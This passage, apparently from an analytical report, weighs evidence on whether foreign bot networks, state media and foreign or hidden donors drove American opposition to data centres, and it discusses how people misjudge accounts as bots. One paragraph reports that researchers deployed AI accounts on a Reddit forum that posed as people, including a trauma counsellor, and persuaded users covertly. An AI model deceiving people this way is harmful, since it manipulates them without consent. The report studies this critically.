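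The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Most posts were links, several to local coverage of an auction in which the price had reached its legal maximum. Linvill thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

His search could find only accounts that had used one hashtag, so it is weak evidence about the other 140 or so. People can also read a post without liking it. Still, it was the only public test of X's claim by anyone outside the company, and he could run it only because X had left a searchable word in its screenshots.

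OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June. Linvill recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's report and called the two sets "very, very clearly connected", and DiResta also thought they looked like part of one network. X's announcement is therefore a second company's confirmation that the fake accounts existed, but it probably describes the same campaign that OpenAI had reported.

### Graphika and Alethea

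Graphika had followed the data-centre debate on several platforms for a year. In June its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*) that the firm had seen no organised or large-scale foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that commented on various social issues and "sporadically" mentioned American technology companies. The other was a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. She said domestic users were leading the conversation.

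Graphika identified 119 fake accounts on ten platforms and linked them to Spamouflage, according to a later news item, Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find*. The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centres and technological competition between the United States and China. The item doesn't break down the posts by subject or give engagement figures, so the total shows only that Spamouflage had taken up the topic on many platforms. The accounts also averaged about 12 per platform, a tiny number given that most of the platforms have millions of users.

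Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers more countries and more kinds of activity than the other analyses. It divides what the company saw between January and June into three layers, the first of which is state media. Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets mentioned data centres about 700 times, or roughly four times a day. About 46 of the Chinese articles contrasted China's success with American failure. Some of the Chinese coverage was in Chinese for readers at home, so it could hardly have turned voters in Utah or Virginia against data centres.

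The second layer is covert. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants invented stories on imitation news sites, used a fake TechCrunch site to publish a false claim that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake would strike near a data centre in Hrazdan, Armenia, within 35 days. A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeated the claim. A second story, published under a real journalist's name on a fake Gizmodo page, argued that the data centre's power supply was inadequate. These are the clearest fabrications in Alethea's analysis. They show that Russian operators are willing to spread false stories about a data centre, but they aren't evidence that the operators have done so in the United States.

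Alethea also includes Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel that Western authorities link to a Russian state-owned conglomerate. Rybar posted about the burden of data centres on ordinary Americans and dismissed OpenAI's report, insisting that the resistance was "organic". Alethea reads this as an attempt to discredit any future accusation against Rybar. That may well be so, but American opposition can still be mostly organic, and Alethea also calls it homegrown.

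The third layer consists of the Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", and a cluster of TikTok accounts that publish nearly identical AI-narrated videos. Alethea describes the pages as a way to "manufacture the appearance of organic, grassroots consensus". It also compares the videos with financial and sports content farms, which mass-produce cheap material for advertising money. Payment records might show whether the motive was political or commercial, but Meta and the advertisers hold them.

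According to its note on method, the analysis calls posts "coordinated" based on an assessment of "non-organic seeding and amplification patterns" by Artemis, Alethea's own monitoring software. Alethea doesn't publish the thresholds, the error rate or a comparison with ordinary accounts, so outsiders can't test that judgement, though they can look up the RT and China Daily headlines the analysis cites.

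Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building more of them, according to TNW. That overlooks the work by Graphika and Alethea, though both sell monitoring services and so have reasons to find threats too. Linvill and Sadek give the most sceptical assessments, and of the two only Sadek has such a product to sell.

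### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who want to describe how far a campaign spread often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories:

1. The campaign stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its own community on any of them.
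3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news organisations repeat its message.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call to violence.

The scale measures where a message travels, not whether anybody believes it. Investigators can apply it within days because they can count platforms and look for prominent reposts without running a survey. But a message can reach a high category without persuading anyone, for instance if a senator repeats a claim to voters who already believed it.

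OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. Most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement, and it found no sign that real accounts with large audiences had repeated the false claim about stolen data, or that the claim had spread beyond X. The published report gives no separate category for the data-centre cluster. CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 1 and 2, and the 2 would make sense as the data-centre cluster's rating. OpenAI writes that the cluster's content went out on several platforms, which would put it in Category Two if there was no breakout.

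Low engagement is normal for such campaigns. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta writes that the networks had published 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so an average would hide how uneven the results were. She also warns that likes can overstate an audience, because some accounts in a network exist only to boost the others.

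AI doesn't seem to have changed this much so far. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a November 2025 review of several well-documented operations, concludes that AI let them produce more material faster, but that the quality remained low. Linvill told Tang in October that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". He thought it did more damage by harassing members of the Chinese diaspora until they stopped speaking out. OpenAI's first cluster had the same aim, and neither the Breakout Scale nor an American opinion poll would show that a dissident had stopped posting.

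### The campaigns and the polls

Polls show what the campaigns would have had to achieve to explain the backlash. Several pollsters have asked Americans about data centres, in different ways:

| Poll | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Registered voters evenly split on having one nearby |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | 49% opposed new ones in their area |
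| Gallup | May 2026 | 71% opposed them in their area |
| Heatmap | Early June 2026 | More than half supported a moratorium |
| University of Pennsylvania | Early August 2026 | 61% opposed new ones in their area |
| YouGov | Late August 2026 | 24% called them good for the country and 47% bad |

The rows don't form one trend. Different questions and samples could easily account for the apparent ten-point fall in local opposition over the summer between the Gallup and Pennsylvania figures. Heatmap's two results aren't directly comparable either, since somebody might accept a data centre nearby and still want a national pause. The safest comparison is between Pennsylvania's own surveys, which show a rise of 12 points in about five months.

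All 90 posts that Linvill found date from January, before the first Pennsylvania survey, so any effect they had should already be included in that survey's 49 per cent. They could explain the later rise only if they persuaded people months after publication, even though X had suspended the accounts.

The numbers make the theory even less likely. Twelve per cent of American adults is about 32 million people, so if the 90 posts had caused the change, each would have had to turn about 360,000 people against data centres. Even if each of X's 200 accounts had posted three times, every post would have had to turn more than 50,000 people, and the accounts Linvill found had no engagement at all.

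Timing doesn't rule out an effect from the other foreign material, because Alethea's state-media articles and the Bangladeshi Facebook pages appeared throughout the period in which opposition rose. But four mentions a day across the state media of three countries is very little compared with the American coverage that many of them were copying. The Facebook pages are more likely to have had some influence, since they have real followers and their pictures collected thousands of likes. Nobody has measured whether those users changed their minds or already disliked data centres and enjoyed the joke.

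This comparison makes it very unlikely that the known fake accounts caused the national shift, but it can't exclude small effects. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a campaign that had persuaded 1% of adults, or 2.7 million people. National polls also can't detect an effect in one county, where a few dozen extra people at a hearing might matter.

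It also gives no evidence about campaigns that nobody has found. Linvill couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, which would leave no network of fake accounts to detect, but he told WNYC that it had no need to. He also thought Chinese state media cared much more about promoting China's own data centres than about American neighbourhoods.

### Can fake comments persuade anyone?

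Experiments can separate the effect of fake comments from that of everything else in the news, because researchers decide at random who sees the comments. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021), by Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle, is the best-known study of this kind. It covered three political issues and had 2,353 participants, some of whom saw pro-Russian comments like those astroturfers post. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of participants who had not seen the comments.

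The comments moved readers' opinions towards the Russian position and left them less certain of their own views. The researchers also tested three kinds of inoculation, meaning a warning or rebuttal given in advance. The only one that worked rebutted the specific arguments participants were about to read, and its protection soon wore off. A general warning that paid commentators exist didn't help. *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2022) reported that such comments can also distort what readers think the public believes.

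These results show that fake comments can persuade people who read them, which is a different matter from showing that a real campaign persuades a country. Participants in an experiment read what the researchers put in front of them, while almost nobody saw the posts about capacity auctions. The two questions fit together in a simple way:

people persuaded = people who read the posts × share of readers who change their minds

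A comment that persuades 5 per cent of its readers changes ten minds if 200 people read it and none if nobody does, however well the operators have written it. A reader with no firm opinion about a distant country's foreign policy is also probably easier to sway than a resident who has already been to three hearings about the site at the end of her road.

AI-written propaganda can also persuade readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns, GPT-3 articles making the same points, or nothing. About 24 per cent of those who read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the originals and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Today's models write much better than GPT-3. But participants read full articles and gave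 their opinions straight afterwards, so these figures are probably an upper limit on the effect of a short comment that someone scrolls past.

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post well over a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Users there award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers' draft paper reported that the AI accounts were three to six times as successful as human commenters. After the forum's moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious and the researchers agreed not to publish. The result may not apply to the data-centre campaign, because users of r/changemyview have asked to be persuaded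 and the AI accounts could tailor a reply to each person, whereas the campaign's accounts mostly posted links and cartoons that weren't addressed to anyone in particular.

Studies of actual covert campaigns have found much smaller effects. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 American Twitter users twice in late 2017 and compared those who had interacted with accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency with those who had not. They found no substantial change on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted with the accounts already tended to be strongly partisan. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with records of what appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful relationship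 between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

Neither study assigned exposure at random, and both could have missed small effects or effects on people outside their samples. They also predate language models that can hold a tailored conversation with every user. But the operation they studied was far larger and better staffed than the one that posted about capacity auctions, and it reached real audiences.

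## Tracing money and hidden sponsors

A sponsor can pay real people instead of using fake accounts. Campaigners and influencers post under their own names and mostly in their own words, so searching for copied text or mapping synchronised accounts is unlikely to reveal who is paying them. Investigators look for the sponsor in tax filings, foundations' grant lists and contracts. A payment found there is only the first of several things accusers need to show, though they often treat it as proof of a campaign.

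### A chain of four links

To show that a hidden sponsor is behind a group's campaign, an accuser has to establish that:

1. money reached the group;
2. the donor meant it for this cause;
3. it changed what the group did; and
4. the sponsor was hidden, either from the public or from the people taking part.

The first link is often easy to check, because American charities list the grants they make in their tax returns. A grant agreement or a stated purpose can establish the second. The third needs a comparison with the group's behaviour before the money arrived or with similar groups that received none. The fourth depends on whether people could have found out who was paying.

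Evidence that falls short on one of these points may still support a smaller claim. A group that a donor openly pays to fight data centres is running a sponsored campaign, but not a covert one. An accuser who proves only the first point has shown just that the group has a donor.

Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 95 per cent sure the money arrived. If it did, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the donor meant it for data centres. If so, she sees a 40 per cent chance that it changed the group's behaviour, and if the behaviour did change, a 50 per cent chance that the sponsor was hidden. The probability of the whole accusation is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, even though she is almost certain about the payment.

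The second link is hard to establish because money is interchangeable. A grant for protecting forests may free up other funds for a data-centre campaign, but by that reasoning every donor, including members who send $20 a year, has paid for everything the group does. Grants for general running costs are more ambiguous, since the donor accepts whatever the group decides to do. Dates can help, because a donor who gave in 2018 is unlikely to have had a 2025 campaign in mind.

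### The $39 million

The American Energy Institute, a Texas nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, published its report on foreign money in April 2026. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, told The Center Square that opposition to data centres was "not organic or purely local" and that a network of groups with more than $39 million in foreign funding was fuelling it. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* breaks the total down:

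| Donor | Approximate amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation, Switzerland | $18.4 million | 350.org, Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change |
| Hansjörg Wyss, Swiss billionaire | $14.0 million | Indivisible, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA |
| KR Foundation, Denmark | $3.5 million | 350.org, Friends of the Earth, Oil Change International |
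| Quadrature Climate Foundation, UK | $3.2 million | 350.org, John Muir Project |
| Chris Hohn, British hedge-fund manager | $0.2 million | Extinction Rebellion |

The first link is well supported, since the figures come from public records. The second is much weaker. Masley checked the sources and found that most of the donations were spread over ten years or longer and that the $39 million total covers everything the groups do. Divided evenly over ten years and 12 groups, that comes to $325,000 per group per year. A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation told the Free Beacon that the foundation "was not involved" in the December 2025 letter calling for a moratorium and that its grants to the signatories were unrelated. The other donors and the groups didn't respond.

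For the third link, the accusers would have to show that the groups would have behaved differently without the money. Most of the recipients are environmental groups, which already had reasons to oppose buildings that use so much electricity. The 12 groups cited by the American Energy Institute are only about 5 per cent of the 230 or more organisations that signed the letter. If foreign foundations support about 5 per cent of all such groups, we would expect the same share among the signers if the money made no difference. Nobody seems to have counted how many comparable groups had the same donors and didn't sign.

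Isaac's best evidence is his account, in the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), of local Sierra Club chapters coaching residents in six states to block zoning changes. That would show an organised campaign, but it doesn't connect the coaching to Wyss, whose gifts to the Sierra Club totalled $2.1 million.

The sponsors weren't well hidden either. Americans for Public Trust, the watchdog group that compiled the data, used the foreign charities' own annual reports and grant databases, its director told Congress (Sutherland 2026). The main exception is the Berger Action Fund, Wyss's political vehicle. Masley notes that the law doesn't generally require it to name its contributors, although its connection to Wyss is well known.

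Masley also objects to how others used the report. The American Energy Institute didn't claim that any of the money was Chinese, but The Center Square's article quoted an advocate who called the funding "classic political warfare" and spoke at length about communist China. Readers could easily have concluded that Beijing was paying. However, the Nebraska Attorney General's Office wrote in a letter that the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, through which the donor Hohn does most of his giving, has documented ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Even if that is right, Hohn accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the $39 million.

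The available financial records don't support Kevin O'Leary's claim that a foreign-financed fund of "millions, hundreds of millions of dollars" was behind his opponents in Utah. Evan Halper of the Washington Post looked at the tax filings on a website that O'Leary's firm had cited. He reported in *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* that the foreign-linked money that might have supported opposition to data centres came to tens of thousands of dollars. The site also listed a $460,000 donation to a Utah political committee, but that money had gone to an independent's unsuccessful Senate campaign in 2022. WNYC reported that Alliance for a Better Utah had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each of the previous ten years. If someone had secretly paid the group millions, its accounts would have shown much more revenue.

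### From $39 million to $2 billion

The larger figure comes from Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026). Lyman writes that foreign-linked charities have sent more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that "a significant portion" now goes to the organisations driving the campaign against data centres. He doesn't say how large that portion is.

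The total covers hundreds of groups working on climate, conservation, health and other subjects, mostly over a decade. Americans for Public Trust had already raised it to more than $2.65 billion in a revised report. The $39 million that the American Energy Institute identified, largely from the same data, is about 1.5 per cent of the revised total. The real share could be higher, because some donors give through intermediaries, but the published records don't support the word "significant".

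Lyman also lays out what he calls the cleanest chain in the public record. He found a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund in a list that the foundation itself publishes. The fund's sister organisation signed the letter to Congress in December 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his moratorium bill the following March. But Lyman doesn't show that the grant was for work on data centres, and the foundation told Halper that it "does not provide funding to block or oppose data centers". The sister organisation was also one of more than 230 signatories, and signing took almost no resources.

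Lyman's evidence connecting the European money to China is weaker still. In 2018 the Oak Foundation gave $1 million to ClimateWorks, a climate charity, to make China's overseas construction programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, less polluting. Lyman calls this and similar grants "direct policy and financial ties" to the Chinese state. Masley replies that a climate charity had an obvious reason to do this work, because China was then the developing world's largest public financier of coal power. The grant was also small next to the $65 million that Oak's environment programme gave out in 2019, and it had nothing to do with American data centres.

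Lyman is more cautious in places than the politicians who cite him. He leaves it to tax authorities, intelligence agencies and the officials who enforce the law on foreign agents to determine whether the various actors formally coordinate. He considers their "convergence on a single policy outcome" to be documented, but environmentalists, Chinese state media and residents can all want fewer data centres without any of them paying the others. He also writes of his evidence, "None of this is hidden," which would be odd if the campaign were covert.

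### The Singham network

The accusation is stronger against Neville Roy Singham, an American who made his fortune in software, lives in Shanghai and finances left-wing organisations. In 2023 the New York Times described a network of groups that shared staff and office space, reposted one another's articles and closely followed Chinese government positions. Singham shared an office with a Chinese media company that promotes China abroad, and he had attended a Communist Party workshop on international propaganda. Lyman cites a Fox News review of tax filings, according to which entities Singham controlled sent about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, including the anti-war group CodePink.

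To show Chinese influence on data centre campaigns, an accuser has to trace the money from Beijing to Singham and then from Singham to the campaigners. Lyman's main evidence for the first step is a 2024 chargesheet in which the Delhi police named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" of the network that included an Indian news site. He writes in his conclusion that the Chinese source of these payments was "judicially identified", but a chargesheet sets out police accusations before a trial. When he wrote, no group in the network had faced charges under the American law on foreign agents. He later reported that federal prosecutors in New York were conducting a criminal investigation.

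The evidence for the second half is stronger. The Times found that organisations in the network supplied about a quarter of CodePink's budget. In January 2026, CodePink published an article attacking two of Meta's data-centre projects as part of a new Cold War on China. Members of the network also interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties, although one group, the People's Forum, publicly named and defended Singham as a donor in 2021.

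It is much less clear that the money was meant for fighting data centres or that it changed anything. CodePink opposed American policy towards China in general, and its spokeswoman, Melissa Garriga, told Halper that data centres aren't a main focus. She called the institute's claim that her group is a mouthpiece for the Chinese government "false and defamatory". Masley went through the signatories to the moratorium letter and found only two with credible ties to the network. One had listed Singham among its donors in 2015, and the other had a CodePink co-founder on its advisory board.

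Lyman stood by his findings when Halper asked about them. He said the report showed a clear foreign influence campaign, that most of the foreign resources went into social-media campaigns, and that someone should investigate how the nonprofits coordinate. He also agreed that Americans have "serious concerns that need to be heard". The fake accounts that OpenAI found are a separate matter. They did not reach a meaningful wider audience, and neither OpenAI nor the institute has connected them to Singham.

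### Twenty-one local campaigns

Lyman's second report, published on 29 June 2026, gives the best remaining evidence. It covers the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist-Leninist party whose leaders overlap heavily with the executives of Singham's nonprofits. The party took part in 21 local campaigns in 14 states. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, a companion website from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, reports that the results include ten temporary bans, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. It describes the party as a "critical mobilizer" in campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked $23.6 billion of investment.

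Five projects make up that sum:

| Project | Value | The party's part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | Supported a residents' group | The village called the project not feasible and the developer withdrew |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | About $5 billion | Led the campaign | The county paused permits, then passed a two-year moratorium |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | Worked with a local coalition and another socialist group | The city refused to annex the land and the project moved outside its limits |
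| Chandler, Arizona | About $2 billion | Two chapters brought residents to city hall | The council rejected the project 7–0 |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Supported a residents' group | Google withdrew |

In DeForest and Franklin Township, which account for 55 per cent of the total, residents' groups did most of the organising. The institute's own entry for Franklin Township describes the party as a participant that "touted the win". In DeForest, local reporters had also exposed the project's confidentiality agreements. The party may have helped to stop the whole $12 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much it helped.

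Prince George's County is the clearest case. The party's local chapter taught residents to canvass, its petition collected more than 20,000 signatures and its rallies drew hundreds of people. The public radio station WAMU reported that the party was leading the fight. Masley, who lives nearby, accepts that the party was responsible for the pause there. He thinks its organising in Charlotte, North Carolina, was also substantial. Members there went door to door and filled the hearing at which the city council voted 11–0 for a 150-day moratorium.

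The party's effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because Lyman doesn't compare these places with ones where it was absent. In his first report he counted at least 54 local moratoriums by mid-May, and in the second he credited the party's campaigns with ten by the end of June, so more than 40 places passed one without a campaign on his list. The party also lost in Louisville, Kentucky, and in Sangamon County, Illinois, where the board approved a project 17–10. In Monterey Park, California, it was one of six partners in a coalition, but about 86 per cent of voters backed a permanent ban, so the result probably didn't depend on any one partner.

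The biggest gap in the evidence is between Singham's money and the party. The party isn't among the six nonprofits that received the $278 million, and Masley found nothing in the second report showing that Singham funds it. It dates from 2004, well before Singham built his network. One of Lyman's sources, a wealthy Marxist who used to organise alongside Singham, says that the party controls two of Singham's nonprofits, which would mean the party influences his network rather than the reverse. Shared leaders could still mean shared offices, staff time or publicity, which would subsidise the party even if it never received a cheque.

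Lyman's later article, *Why California Is a Crucial Artery in Beijing's Campaign Against American AI*, argues that much of the party's funding is exempt from public reporting, so Americans can't see whether China pays for it. That is a fair reason to investigate, but it is almost no evidence of Chinese funding, because the records would be just as incomplete if every dollar came from members in Maryland. Members of Congress have nonetheless treated the connection as settled. In a July letter, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) calls the party "the political arm of the Singham network".

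The party's work on data centres was also public. Its members campaigned under its name, and a chapter in Cleveland posted "WE WON" on Instagram the day the city denied a permit. Residents who signed the petition in Prince George's County could see who was collecting signatures. Whether they knew about Singham matters only if his money paid for the petition drive, which nobody has shown.

### Anonymous donors on both sides

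Food & Water Watch, a Washington group, did more to advance a national moratorium than any of the foreign-funded groups above. *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), by Power the Future, a nonprofit that supports domestic energy production, describes Food & Water Watch's role. It was the first national organisation to call for a moratorium, in October 2025, and it openly organised the December letter six weeks later. One of its organisers told WIRED that a New York moratorium bill was "our idea".

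Food & Water Watch's funding is harder to see. Its two largest institutional gifts in 2023 were $6.1 million from the Columbus Foundation in Ohio and $2.15 million from the Santa Barbara Foundation in California. Power the Future infers that both came through donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and then recommends where the charity should send it. The recipient's records show the charity's name, not the donor's. The group says it doesn't publicly name individual donors.

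This is a better example of hidden money than Wyss's published grants, but no evidence connects the gifts to the call for a moratorium. They arrived two years before it, and the anonymous donor could be anyone, including someone who gave because they oppose factory farming. Power the Future accepts that the residents at town halls are real and their concerns legitimate, but says their talking points "were written in Washington". It cites a Sierra Club toolkit in Georgia with ready-made emails and graphics. A published toolkit, like the template letters in the British copyright consultation, is evidence of open organising.

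The accusers have anonymous donors too. DeSmog's *American Energy Institute (AEI)*, a profile by a site critical of the fossil-fuel industry, lists $875,000 in grants to the institute. Of that, $725,000 came in 2023 and 2024 from DonorsTrust, which manages donor-advised funds for conservatives. The institute's sister trade association consists mainly of fossil-fuel companies, which would profit from supplying power to data centres. By the same test, none of this shows that oil money bought the report on foreign donors, since Isaac was promoting fossil fuels long before the grants and there is no evidence that a donor asked for a report about data centres.

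The Wyss Foundation similarly told Halper that the reports were an attempt by "big crypto special interests" to manipulate the public. Lyman did once work for Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company, and his institute campaigns for American computing infrastructure. Those facts are a reason to check his figures, but they don't show that a company paid for his conclusions.

Some of the opponents' money is easy to trace and comes from ordinary sources. Kyle Schmidt, a three-time Trump voter who organised his neighbours against a Google data centre near Tulsa, told Halper that they were paying for their lawsuit with small donations from door-knocking and a barbecue in a car park. The only large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000.

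### Influencers paid to promote American AI

Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The committee must disclose its donors, who include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social-media influencers, through an agency, to promote American AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged the influencers to discuss how China's progress could endanger American jobs, privacy and national security.

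This case completes more of the chain than any of the claims about data-centre opponents, because the money went to the people speaking and paid for a particular message. A foundation that gives a climate group a general grant doesn't know what the group will publish in five years, whereas an agency that hires an influencer for a campaign tells her what the campaign is about.

The third link is probable but varies from person to person. Some of the influencers may already have distrusted Chinese AI, and a paid post can be sincere. But a post counts as organic here only if nobody paid for it, and without the fee many of the influencers would presumably have posted about something else. The agency also added a step between the sponsor and the audience. Viewers who see a familiar influencer talking about her worries may not look for a political group behind her, and Build American AI generally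 doesn't have to disclose its own donors because of its tax status.

The same organisation also campaigns openly. It announced in Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) that it would spend millions of dollars on the data-centre debate, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash, more than the foreign donations to all 12 of the American Energy Institute's groups over about a decade. Viewers can discount an advertisement that names its sponsor, but not an influencer whose sponsor they don't know about. Neither campaign shows that Americans who support data centres are insincere, just as CodePink's funding doesn't discredit a resident in Utah.

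### A coalition whose members didn't know its funder

In spring 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that organisers had recruited child-safety groups to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition without telling them that OpenAI was funding it. OpenAI's interest in the subject was already public, because that January it had joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a proposed California ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

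OpenAI's money reached the coalition and served its purpose, so the first two links hold. The third is harder to judge, because the groups already wanted stronger protection for children and there is no reason to think that OpenAI changed their opinions. But OpenAI did fund a coalition for them to join. Secrecy alone can change behaviour here, because a group that would have refused to lend its name to an AI company's campaign lost the chance to refuse.

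Most definitions of astroturfing focus on deceiving the audience, but here the organisers also hid OpenAI's involvement from the participants. An investigator who interviewed the members would have found organic groups with long records and honest opinions, and analysing their posts would not have revealed the covert campaign's link to OpenAI. Lawmakers who saw the list of supporters had good reason to believe that each group cared about children, but less reason to treat the list as independent support for the company's preferred rules. OpenAI had itself used subpoenas to ask some of its critics who was funding them.

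### AI-safety advocacy and its funders

AI-safety groups face a similar accusation. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays their salaries. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Bordelon suggested that the network was steering Washington towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as bias, in ways that might help leading AI companies.

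Here the first link is solid, and the second is stronger than in the data-centre cases because Open Philanthropy gave the money specifically to put people with technical knowledge into government. But funding experts doesn't necessarily mean funding a particular opinion, and Horizon denied that it was promoting a particular policy agenda. Without the money, there would have been fewer fellows in those offices. Showing that it changed policy would require comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, because senators who already worried about AI were probably more likely to want a fellow.

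Funders also select people who agree with them, which can be mistaken for persuading them. If a foundation supports twenty researchers who already fear that humans could lose control of AI, they will sound alike, publish more and appear at more hearings. Their views are still organic, but their agreement gives a senator weaker evidence than agreement among twenty separately funded researchers would.

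That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund fellows working on AI in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Outside organisations have paid for congressional fellows for decades, so a funded fellow is weak evidence of a plot. The companies had a more direct financial interest in the resulting laws than Open Philanthropy did, but Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies too. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

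Most funding for AI safety groups can be traced. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, publishes a database listing each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. The database includes a $5.16 million grant in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which later organised a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also publishes its grants. The Future of Life Institute names the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin as the source of its largest donation, worth about $665 million when he made it in 2021.

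But a database helps only those who search it. A reader who sees five safety groups quoted in an article won't learn there that three share a funder, and a legislator meeting a fellow has little reason to look up who paid for the fellowship. Groups could easily fix this by naming their largest funders in testimony and open letters, where people would see the names.

Disclosure gaps are larger in political spending. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and opposes Leading the Future's candidates. But Public First Action has the same tax status as Build American AI, so neither generally has to name its other donors, and voters who see their advertisements can't be sure who else is paying for them.

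## Motivated attribution: why people see coordination among their opponents

Most people who traced money in the data-centre dispute hoped to find something in the other side's accounts. Motivated attribution means judging that critics are coordinated because one wants that to be true. Someone can do this without lying if she looks hard for signs of coordination among people who annoy her, never looks among her friends, and honestly reports what she found.

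### How people decide that an account is a bot

In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether each of 24 Twitter profiles belonged to a human or a bot. Only participants who knew Twitter well showed a political bias. They rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like even when the account was obviously human or obviously automated, although the researchers had expected politics to matter most for ambiguous accounts. Participants found accounts that shared their opinions more credible, which seems to explain the difference. The evidence is modest because the effect appeared in only a subgroup of the 151 participants, but it suggests that experience with a platform doesn't protect people from the bias.

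In an experiment with 656 American participants, *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (Yan et al., 2021) found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. Both errors suited the participants' politics, but wishful thinking isn't the only possible cause. American news had covered Russian accounts supporting Donald Trump for years, so a Democrat who guessed "bot" for a conservative profile may have been relying on what she had read about how common such bots were.

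People also check accounts selectively. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) summarises later studies in which users were less likely to examine an account that shared their stance, and more likely to engage with a human-like bot from their own party. Selective checking also occurs outside politics. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students dipped a paper strip in saliva to test for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Those who thought the strip showed they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

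Selective checking can mislead even a careful investigator. Suppose 1,000 accounts oppose a data centre and 1,000 support it, and 50 on each side are fake. A detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real people would flag about 95 accounts on each side. An investigator who supports the project and runs the detector only on its opponents could truthfully say that every suspicious account she found was on the other side.

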